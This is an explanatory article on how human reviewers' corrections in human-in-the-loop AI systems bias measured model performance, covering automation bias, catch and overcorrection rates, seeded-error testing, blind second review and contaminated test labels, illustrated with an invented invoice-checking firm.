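# Feedback Loops in Human-in-the-Loop AI: How Reviewer Corrections Bias Measured Performance

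## What human review records

In human-in-the-loop AI, a model does part of a task while people guide it, correct it or make the final decision. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives better accuracy and reliability as the purpose. Much of this work is clerical. Accounts departments use such systems to process invoices, statistical agencies to code survey answers, and land offices to transcribe old registers. The model answers every case, people review some or all of the answers, and the software records what the reviewers did.

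Organisations then use that record as evidence about the model. But a month in which reviewers changed 3% of the outputs does not necessarily mean that the model was wrong 3% of the time. Tracing how a single entry gets into the record helps show why.

### From model output to log entry

A hypothetical firm receives 10,000 invoices a month and uses a model to judge, yes or no, whether each one matches its order. One invoice bills for twelve chairs when the order was for ten, and the model answers yes. It also gives a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the answer is to be right.

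Developers obtain this number in several ways, some much better than others. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now in government use in Bangladesh, where a model drafts a structured record from each scanned page. Each field's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to any token (a short piece of text) in its answer. A randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 92 to 97% of the time, depending on the field. A model's stated confidence and the agreement between its repeated runs are weaker guides. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested these measures with two models on invoices and advertising order forms. They ranked a correct field above a wrong one only 54 to 74% of the time, where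 guessing gives 50%.

The score usually feeds the routing, the rule that decides which cases a person reviews before the output is used. Those cases form the review queue. The rest are auto-accepted cases, whose output is used without human review. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) routes by a confidence threshold when it converts written descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes. *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, from BLS, puts the share of codes assigned automatically at about 92% for 2021–22 and 81% for 2023, when a new classification scheme came in. The invented firm similarly ranks the month's invoices by confidence and sends the 2,000 lowest to reviewers.

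The length of a review queue is therefore a poor sign of how good the model is. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that flagged every output scoring below 0.99 would have sent reviewers 0.9% of the outputs under one configuration and 41.0% under another. Some of that spread may be an artefact, because in the configurations where the model wrote text before answering, the score could come from a point before the final answer. Even so, anyone who compared only the queues would have misjudged how much the configurations differed in accuracy.

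The invented chair invoice has a low score, so it goes into the queue. A reviewer sees the model's yes next to the invoice and the order, and can accept or change it. How much work it takes to accept an answer depends on the design of the screen. In the Bangladeshi system, a page gets only a quick check if all its fields score at least 0.99 and the validation rules raise no warning. The screen shows the scan next to the extracted values, which are enlarged, and the reviewer can confirm them all with one keystroke. Reviewers check other pages field by field, and a second person approves every record. When Munim and colleagues applied the confidence rule to register index pages from villages outside the training data, only 19 of the 2,702 pages that passed contained a mistake. A reviewer who confirmed such pages without looking at the scans would therefore nearly always be right.

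Suppose the invented reviewer misses the two extra chairs and accepts. The software then writes a log entry. AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data*, the documentation of a review service that Amazon has closed to new customers, shows what such an entry might contain. For a document-reading task, the entry holds the model's full response, the condition that triggered the review, the reviewer's answer, the reviewer's ID and the time of submission. It can also hold the seconds of active work, 40.543 in the worked example. No field records whether the model was right, so anyone reading the log has to infer that from whether the two answers agree. For image moderation, the entry contains even less because it keeps only positive responses and leaves out a reviewer's answer of "No content".

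Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that firms log more, including a reason code and any later correction. The paper presents a design and does not measure any reviewers. It also sorts reviews by outcome. A reviewer may correct a machine error, accept a machine error, needlessly change a correct output, or escalate a case that remains unclear. Only escalation can be identified from the reviewer's action alone, because telling the other outcomes apart requires knowing the right answer.

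### Scoring, routing and training

A firm can use the entry for the invented chair invoice in three ways. One is to score the model by comparing its output with the reviewer's final answer. That answer then serves as the reference label, the answer treated as correct, and the invoice counts as a success.

It can also use the entry to adjust routing, by moving the threshold or changing the confidence scores. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a Northeastern University post about invoice coding, suggests that a long pause over a prediction is a sign of doubt, and that a system could learn from such pauses which fields are hard. It can train the next model on the entry, too. The same post, whose author has worked with the invoice-coding company PredictAP, reports that PredictAP retrains its models daily on customers' corrections.

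In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) make much the same division for AI judges, models that grade the output of other models. A judge's score can inform people, determine which cases get reviewed or which version goes live, or supply training labels. They argue that once a score drives a change, someone has to test the changed system by measures independent of the judge. At least the same testing seems necessary when the score comes from a reviewer's click.

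Engineers use terms from dynamical systems theory to call feedback open-loop if the firm only stores it, and closed-loop if it changes how the system later behaves. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) warns that closed-loop systems, unlike open-loop ones, are hard to predict from their components.

BLS closed a loop of this kind after the pandemic began. In 2020 its staff hand-coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the cases were new to the model. The bureau then added COVID-19 cases to the training process so that the model could take over most of that coding. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a climate-science review that used AI to extract data from published papers, argues for closing such loops on economic grounds, because the cost of only inspecting outputs grows in proportion to the number of papers. Reviewers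 on that project marked 627 of 959 sign-off decisions "modify" or "reject", and some of their findings led to changes in the workflow. They noticed, for example, that the extraction form did not separate a paper's original heat estimates from those taken from other sources.

### One invented month in numbers

Because the firm is invented, we can state which answers were right, which no real firm knows from its log. In the review queue, 500 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong, as are 300 of the 8,000 auto-accepted outputs. Reviewers fix 300 of the 500 errors in the queue and wrongly change 30 of the 1,500 right answers. Every change here is to the yes or no, though real reviewers also edit for reasons other than error.

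| Invented example: what happened to the output | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and changed | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| Reviewed and accepted | 1,470 | 200 | 1,670 |
| Auto-accepted | 7,700 | 300 | 8,000 |
| All invoices | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The log contains only the last column of the table, but the firm would like to know the two middle columns. The table gives several different rates, and people often quote one when they mean another.

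| Rate | Definition | Invented example | Known from the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error rate | Share of the model's outputs that are wrong before any review | 800 of 10,000 = 8.0% | No |
| Correction rate, reviewed cases | Share of reviewed outputs that reviewers changed | 330 of 2,000 = 16.5% | Yes |
| Correction rate, all cases | Share of all outputs that reviewers changed | 330 of 10,000 = 3.3% | Yes |
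| Catch rate (*s*) | Share of wrong outputs in the review queue that reviewers correct | 300 of 500 = 60% | No |
| Overcorrection rate (*f*) | Share of right outputs in the review queue that reviewers wrongly change | 30 of 1,500 = 2% | No |
| Residual error rate | Share of final outputs that are still wrong after review | 530 of 10,000 = 5.3% | No |

Review reduced the number of errors from 800 to 530. The remaining errors are the 300 that nobody reviewed, the 200 that reviewers missed and the 30 that reviewers introduced. Neither correction rate is close to the model error rate of 8.0%. The rate among reviewed outputs is about twice as high because the queue holds the doubtful cases, and the rate among all outputs is less than half as high because it counts every unchanged output as correct. Both rates are based on the same 330 changes, so a correction rate means little without its denominator.

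*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) defines overcorrection in the same way but reports undercorrection, the share of wrong outputs that people leave uncorrected. For the invented firm, that share would be 40%. Lonkar calls it the false-accept rate.

### What an acceptance means

If the invented firm scores its model from the log and counts each acceptance as correct, the model's apparent accuracy on reviewed cases is 83.5%, while its true accuracy is 75%. If the firm also counts the auto-accepted cases as correct, apparent accuracy for the whole month is 96.7%, while true accuracy is 92.0%.

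The model was right in 1,470 of the 1,670 acceptances. In the other 200, including the chair invoice, it was wrong and the reviewer missed the error. So about 12% of the invented invoices that a person approved are wrong, against 3.75% of those that nobody opened. The rate is higher for approved invoices because the routing sent reviewers the harder cases, and they caught only some of the errors. An auditor who assumed that the approved invoices were the safer group would therefore be wrong.

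An acceptance records only that the reviewer did not change the output. In some of the 1,470 acceptances, the reviewer will have compared the invoice with the order line by line, and in others only glanced at the model's yes. The entries look alike, apart perhaps from the review time.

Two well-studied tendencies make a reviewer who only glances at a model's answer more likely to accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to be drawn towards an answer they saw first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for both in 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a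 two-week break, with an AI estimate in view. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement. The AI estimate also influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The study was small and covered only one task, but the participants were specialists doing familiar work.

The effort a correction takes also affects how often reviewers make one. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables in company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type in the right figure made fewer corrections, although both groups checked the same figures.

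A correction rate can therefore fall while the model stays the same. If the reviewers in the invented example grew tired and caught 150 errors instead of 300, the log would show 180 changes, and the correction rate would fall from 16.5% of reviewed cases to 9.0%. The model error rate would still be 8.0%, and the residual error rate would have risen to 6.8%, but a manager might well read the lower correction rate as progress.

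One remedy is to stop recording silence as approval. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, follow this rule in a support system for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. When experts review the system's diagnosis of a chatbot answer, any item they leave unanswered stays "uncertain" and never counts as agreement. The diagnosis also separates "no failure" from "unknown", and "no failure" requires positive evidence that the answer was sound. This care is worthwhile because recorded outcomes can be wrong, as they were in the laboratory's support tickets. Among 2,211 ticket threads, 18% of those flagged "complete" had not been resolved, while 319 resolved threads had never received the flag. Under the same rule, the invented firm would have to record all 8,000 auto-accepted invoices as unknown, along with every acceptance that showed no sign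 of the reviewer having checked the order.

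## Measuring how many errors reviewers miss

The hypothetical firm cannot calculate its 60% catch rate from the log. Measuring it requires giving reviewers cases with known answers and counting the errors they miss. In such experiments, the share of errors that people caught ranges from about a fifth to more than four fifths. That range is too wide for the firm to use a published figure, so it has to test its own reviewers. The experiments are more useful for showing what affects the rate.

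### Why people accept wrong outputs

One reason reviewers miss errors is that making corrections takes effort. Beck and colleagues based their explanation on survey research, where one coder may check another's work with the first code in view. People in that position tend to save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb, trust sources they like and assume that the answers in front of them follow some logic.

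Reviewers may put in the least effort when the model seems most confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which people worked less hard on a case when the AI's prediction was confident. This is often a sensible use of time, but it means the model's confident mistakes get the least scrutiny.

Trust seems to have a similar effect. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly for clinical documents. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more reported checking fewer (a rank correlation of −0.31). They may well have overstated how much they check. Causation could also run the other way, since people who check little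 see few errors that would lower their trust.

Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. In the invented queue, one invoice in four is wrong, so a careful reviewer often finds an error. Among the Bangladeshi register pages that passed the confidence rule, a reviewer would have had to check about 142 pages, on average, to find one with a mistake. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same holds for clerical review, improving the model could reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch, because it would make errors rarer.

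The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, but these counts are too small to rule out a difference in frequency. The experts did move further towards the AI's estimate under the countdown. In the cases where wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, their answers were on average 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it.

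### Catch rates in three experiments

Each participant in the experiment by Beck and colleagues checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, and the last seven counted towards the results. In four of those seven, the figure attributed to the AI was wrong. The researchers had written these mistakes themselves, imitating the kinds that a language model had made on similar reports.

Participants corrected 82% of figures with a simple slip, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong emissions category. They corrected only 31% of errors that they could see only by applying the rules in the instructions. In another table the AI's figure was right, but participants had to know two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% handled it correctly. Both the catch rate and the overcorrection rate depended heavily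 on the case, but with so few tables, the differences may reflect the particular tables as much as the types of error.

Having to type in the correct figure made participants less willing to object, so they missed more errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and accuracy did not differ in a model that controlled for participants' characteristics. The requirement could still hurt a firm that loses more from an overpayment than from a needless query. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the outputs and another correct them.

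A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong didn't matter either, which is some evidence against the idea that early impressions determine how much people trust a system. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who had expressed less favourable views in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had taken that survey.

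PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of these on average, and only one addressed all four.

The errors were a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35 to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians changed something but left the error in. A log that counts any edit as a correction would have recorded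 these as caught errors.

Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance may have fallen because most drafts were sound, and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI. But every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts, so the experiment could not test that explanation. Errors were also not rare, since more than one in five drafts was faulty.

The lowest figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5%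 among very experienced ones.

Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that skilled people can follow bad advice on a large scale, but it did not measure how often they do so at work. Training does not always prevent this. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, those who received some deliberately wrong AI suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial included no untrained physicians, so the course may still have helped.

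### Reviewers who overrule the machine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The online fact-checkers did too, even though they put in less effort when the AI was confident. So a reviewer can be too sceptical of a model's correct answers and still miss its errors.

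In *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. They add that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

The 7% rate of automation bias in the pathology experiment is not directly comparable with the higher figures for the physicians and radiologists. Rosbach and colleagues divided 38 overturned judgements by all 560 assessments made with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. The rate would have been higher if they had divided by only the assessments where the AI was wrong. They also counted only cases in which the expert had been right when working alone, which leaves out errors that the expert and the AI shared. The experts did resist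 the AI more than the radiologists in the mammography experiment did. They followed it across the 25% tumour-cell threshold that the study used to define a correct answer only 67 times, 29 of them for the better, and their estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI than without.

Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, decide which calls to investigate with the help of a computed risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a technical fault made it too high or too low for some calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers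 also opened a case more often when they followed up the underscored calls, which suggests that hotline staff had recognised real risk.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The riskiest calls carried a flag that staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those that the fault had flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, but they would probably have overridden many of these anyway, since they overrode about a third of all flags. A score also counts as wrong here merely if it differs from what the software should have computed, and most wrong scores were close to the intended value.

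De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the call and look up the county's records, and that they had learned the job before the score existed. They ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. The same question will apply to the invented firm once all the invoice clerks who worked there before the model have retired.

Experience appears to help in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. False alarms from the AI reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without AI.

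*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers defer to AI in particular or to any answer already on the page. The researchers showed teachers identical student work with the same wrong score and changed only the supposed source of the score. Silicon Canals, an online outlet, gives the details. The 1,339 teachers, all in Greece, saw a suggested score of five out of ten from either a colleague or an algorithm. The fair score was eight for some teachers and two for others, so the suggestion was either too harsh or too generous. Ticks and crosses already marked which parts of the exercise were right, so the teachers only had to count.

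When the harsh score was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair one. When it was attributed to an algorithm, they were 1.58 points away, and with statistical controls the researchers estimate the increase at 22%. For the generous score, they found no detectable difference between the labels. The AI label therefore increased the harsh score's influence, but teachers' marks fell well short of the fair one under either label. Sánchez cites a similar result for physicians, whose accuracy suffered about equally when the same bad advice came from an AI or a human expert. A second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's answer is therefore open to much the same influence as the first reviewer was.

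The teachers had a low opinion of the algorithm, but Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". In the emissions experiment, by contrast, sceptics were more accurate. Both results can be true because the emissions experiment compared sceptics with enthusiasts, while the grading study compared labels within a generally sceptical group. The teachers also rated the algorithm only after marking the work, so their ratings may partly be attempts to justify what they had just done.

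A low catch rate does not mean that a firm or hospital is worse off with AI. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most when it points to something a person can check easily. An invoice clerk can do this when the order is on the same screen, but may not be able to when the order has to be looked up in another system.

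### How complacency improves the log

Tired reviewers lower the correction rate by missing errors. Reviewers who come to trust the model will probably also make fewer needless changes. Suppose the hypothetical reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 40% and their overcorrection rate falls from 2% to 1%, while the model and routing stay the same.

| Invented example | Attentive reviewers | Complacent reviewers |
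|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 500 in the queue | 300 | 200 |
| Right answers wrongly changed, of 1,500 in the queue | 30 | 15 |
| Correction rate, reviewed cases | 330 of 2,000 = 16.5% | 215 of 2,000 = 10.75% |
| Share of changes that were right | 300 of 330 = 91% | 200 of 215 = 93% |
| Share of accepted outputs that were wrong | 200 of 1,670 = 12% | 300 of 1,785 = 17% |
| Residual error rate | 530 of 10,000 = 5.3% | 615 of 10,000 = 6.15% |

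The firm now lets through 85 more errors a month, and almost any check that starts from the log would miss this. A manager who looked through the reviewers' changes would find a slightly larger share of them justified. The reviewers would also agree with the model more often and probably work faster.

The log would look the same if the reviewers had stayed attentive and the model had improved, making about 300 errors in the queue instead of 500. In that case the firm might be right to shorten the queue. If the reviewers had become complacent, shortening it would reduce review when they were already missing more errors. To tell the two cases apart, the firm has to measure the catch and overcorrection rates separately.

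### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that someone places in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The firm also needs to include outputs it knows are correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on seeded errors alone.

The invented firm starts with past invoices whose right answers it has established independently, say by having two people check each one against the order and asking the supplier about any doubts. It picks 100 that the model got wrong and 500 that the model got right. Over a month, software adds these to the reviewers' usual queue in random order, on the usual screen, with confidence scores similar to those of nearby cases. The reviewers know that the firm runs tests but not which cases are tests. The software must also hold back the results, so that the firm doesn't pay a supplier twice,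 and exclude the test cases from the usual statistics.

The reviewers catch 60 of the 100 seeded errors and wrongly change 10 of the 500 right answers. The estimated catch rate is therefore 60% (95% Wilson interval, 50% to 69%), and the estimated overcorrection rate is 2% (1.1% to 3.6%). The firm can later use these two rates to adjust its raw correction rate.

With an interval that wide, the test can reliably detect only large changes. If reviewers caught 40 of 100 seeded errors the next month, the new interval would be 31% to 50%, and the firm could be fairly sure that the catch rate had changed. A fall from 60 catches to 50 could easily be chance. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points either way, the firm would need about 370 seeded errors. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, so the true uncertainty would be greater if a few people did most of the reviewing.

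Scores for individual reviewers are less reliable still. If ten reviewers each got ten of the seeded errors and all had a true catch rate of 60%, about a third of them would, on average, catch either four or fewer or eight or more, so a ranking of the reviewers would mostly reflect chance.

The 600 test cases add 30% to the month's reviewing. The firm could spread them over several months, but it would then take longer to notice a decline.

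### How closely seeded errors resemble real ones

An audit sample is a better source of seeded errors than the log of reviewer corrections. The firm draws the sample's cases at random, with known probabilities, and has them carefully and independently checked, so the sample includes mistakes that nobody noticed the first time. The log offers a ready supply of mistakes, but only ones that reviewers caught, so a test made from them would contain too many easy cases and overstate the catch rate.

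Inventing errors is risky for a similar reason. Flipping the model's answer on a randomly chosen invoice may produce a yes for an order that plainly does not match, a mistake the model would seldom make. Beck and colleagues reduced this problem by imitating observed model errors. Their participants caught 82% of slips and 31% of errors that require knowledge of the rules. If a firm's reviewers had the same catch rates, a test with equal numbers of each type would give an overall rate of about 57%. But if four in five real errors were of the harder type, the reviewers would catch only 41% of all real errors. The firm should therefore report the catch rate for each type of error, or at least match the mix in the test to that in the audit sample.

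How often reviewers meet errors also matters, because they probably look harder when errors are more common. The invented test barely changes this rate, because the 500 known-right cases keep the share of wrong outputs in the queue at 23%, close to the usual 25%. Where errors are rare, even a few seeded errors can raise the rate sharply. Adding 100 wrong pages to the 2,702 Bangladeshi ones would raise the share of faulty pages sixfold, from 0.7% to 4.2%. The firm could bring the share back down by adding known-right pages, but it would need about 14,000.

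Medical researchers face the same difficulty. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how radiologists behave when cancer is common, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. That is about a hundred times the detection rate for standard reading in the Swedish trial. A catch rate measured on such a set may not hold in the clinic.

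Airports make use of this effect. Screening software inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was not real. This measures how well screeners detect threats and keeps them used to finding them. A firm could do the same with its invoices by telling reviewers at once about each seeded error they missed. It would then be measuring how well people review while being tested, and could not assume they would do as well if the tests stopped.

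Reviewers may also recognise seeded cases by an old date, a supplier that closed last year or an invoice they remember handling. They can then check those cases carefully and take less care with the rest.

### Blind second review

Blind review avoids the problem of unrealistic errors because it uses errors the model actually made. A second person judges a case without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person examines the documents more carefully and decides the correct answer, preferably without knowing who gave which answer.

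Suppose the invented firm draws 300 of the 1,670 accepted invoices at random. About 36 of them will be wrong. If the second reviewers judge 95% of invoices correctly, whether the first answer was right or wrong, they will disagree with about 47 of the acceptances. About 34 of these will be errors that the first reviewer missed, and the other 13 will be the second reviewer's own mistakes. Without the third person, the firm would count all 47 as misses and overstate the true number by almost a third. The other two of the 36 errors will go unnoticed because both reviewers accepted them.

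If careful checking found all 36, the firm could estimate that 12% of its accepted invoices, or about 200, were wrong. It would also check the 330 changes and find that 300 had fixed a real error. Reviewers would therefore have caught 300 of about 500 errors, a catch rate of 60%. The 95% interval, counting only the uncertainty about the misses, runs from about 53% to 67%. This is slightly narrower than the interval from the seeded test, for a similar amount of extra reviewing.

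The method depends on the second reviewers not missing the same errors as the first. In the emissions experiment, most participants got the cases that depended on the rules wrong, so a second participant would often have repeated the first one's mistake. Beck and colleagues make a related point about studies that treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. Annotators who all saw the same suggestion may agree because it influenced them. The same influence can inflate a model's score when the labels were made with its help. To catch errors that require specialist knowledge, the second reviewer has to be a specialist.

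### What review times can show

If the log includes review times, very short ones can help identify reviewers who accept invoices without checking them. For example, a reviewer who accepts hundreds of two-page invoices in one second each is not comparing them with the orders.

Longer review times are much less informative. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly. They also did not slow down for errors, spending 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. They did speed up with practice, from 71 seconds for each of the first three tables to 48 for the rest, and because nearly all of them did, faster reviewing would have been a poor sign of carelessness.

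Time and reviewing performance were only weakly related across participants. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, but when Beck and colleagues controlled for other characteristics, participants who took longer missed fewer errors and also rejected more correct figures. Review times might therefore help the firm compare groups or notice a sudden change, but the firm cannot use them to decide which acceptances to trust. They also cannot replace random sampling. If the firm sends only its fastest acceptances to blind second review, it may find more errors per hour, but it will no longer know how many errors its reviewers miss overall.

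## Labelling a test set without copying the model's mistakes

Suppose the invented firm wants to know whether a new model would judge invoices better than its current one. It needs a test set of cases with reference labels, and it already has 2,000 invoices that people have reviewed. Using the reviewers' final answers as the labels would cost nothing extra, but the reviewers saw the current model's answers before giving their own, so any mistakes they missed would become labels.

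The 200 missed errors and 30 needless changes leave 230 of the 2,000 final answers wrong. A firm might tolerate a test set with 11.5% of its labels wrong if the mistakes were random, but here most of them match the old model's answers.

### How a better model can get a lower score

A model's score is the share of cases in which its answer matches the label. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer matches a wrong label, so the old model scores 83.5% on the reviewed invoices although it is right on only 75%. A perfect model would match only the 1,770 correct labels and score 88.5%.

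Suppose the firm uses these labels to test two candidates to replace the old model. Model A fixes the 300 errors that reviewers caught and repeats the 200 that they missed. It is 90% accurate, but it matches every label except the 30 that reviewers wrongly changed, so it scores 98.5%, ten points more than a perfect model would. Model B is also 90% accurate, but its 200 errors fall on invoices with correct labels, so it matches only 1,570 labels and scores 78.5%. The firm would conclude that Model B is worse than the old model, even though Model B makes 200 errors and the old model makes 500.

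| Invented example: 2,000 reviewed invoices | True accuracy | Score on the reviewers' final answers | Expected score if 11.5% of labels were wrong at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 75% | 83.5% | 69.3% |
| Model A (repeats the 200 missed errors) | 90% | 98.5% | 80.8% |
| Model B (makes 200 different errors) | 90% | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The last column assumes the same number of wrong labels, but with errors unrelated to any model's answers. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, a model with accuracy *a* has an expected score of *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, which equals *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*). Random errors therefore bring the models' expected scores closer together, but a more accurate model still has a higher expected score as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

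Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured a reversal of this kind with two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Students at MIT labelled 360 sentences written by learners of English. They made one set of labels by hand, with a second student checking the first one's work, and another set from each parser's output, which they corrected. The score was the share of words that a parser linked to the right word with the right grammatical relation. The parsers practically tied on the handmade labels, at 82.3% and 82.1%. The first parser led by 89.2% to 84.9% on the labels made from its own output, and the second led by 87.9% to 84.4% on the labels made from its output.

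These students had months of experience. To approve a word, they had to remove a mark from its line on the review form, so they could not approve it by overlooking it. Where the handmade and corrected labels differed, another student chose between them without knowing their source and preferred the handmade ones 57 to 64% of the time.

Wrong labels have also distorted the ranking of much newer models. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark that tests vision models with yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture. Some models that had ranked near the top on the benchmark's main measure then fell to the bottom.

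### How suggestions changed the labels in one experiment

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how language models' suggestions affect annotators on a task where people can reasonably disagree. They hired 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main part of the experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Annotators ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Employers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them ticked it.

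A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen. One saw them as a list under the excerpt, one saw the same list labelled as coming from AI, and one saw them as highlighted options on the form. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with downloadable weights.

Schroeder and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's tags that are also in the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. If a model tagged 12 excerpts with a theme, and 8 excerpts had that theme in the reference labels, including 6 of the model's 12, precision would be 0.5, recall 0.75 and F1 0.6.

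GPT-4 had an average F1 of .47 and Llama .44 when scored against the control group's labels. Both reached .79 when scored against labels from people who had seen the model's own list. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons. GPT-4's F1 rose from .28 to .82 on the theme of trust in community organisations. It stayed at .81 on the theme of hopes for life after the pandemic, because GPT-4 and the unassisted annotators already largely agreed.

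The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher learned about New Yorkers. Without them, annotators found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, making this the least common of three personal motives. When annotators saw GPT-4's list, they found the motive in 19 excerpts, tying it for second.

Annotators who saw suggestions showed none of the usual warning signs. They felt more confident than the control group, said they understood the task better, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often. They also didn't rush, spending an average of 66 to 91 seconds on an excerpt, compared with 54 in the control group, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

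Annotators also agreed with each other more. In the control group, only 8% of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen were ticked by all five people. When the form highlighted those tags in advance, the share was 38%.

Agreement among labellers is weak evidence of quality when they have all seen the same suggestion, as Beck and colleagues warned. Suppose each of five people has a 60% chance of ticking a tag. All five will tick it about 8% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 80%, all five will tick it about 33% of the time, whether the tag is right or wrong.

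Agreement from a second model is not much better evidence that a label is correct. GPT-4 and Llama had an F1 of .62 when scored against each other, higher than either had against the unassisted annotators. Both models may have been right where the annotators were wrong, or they may have mislabelled the themes in similar ways.

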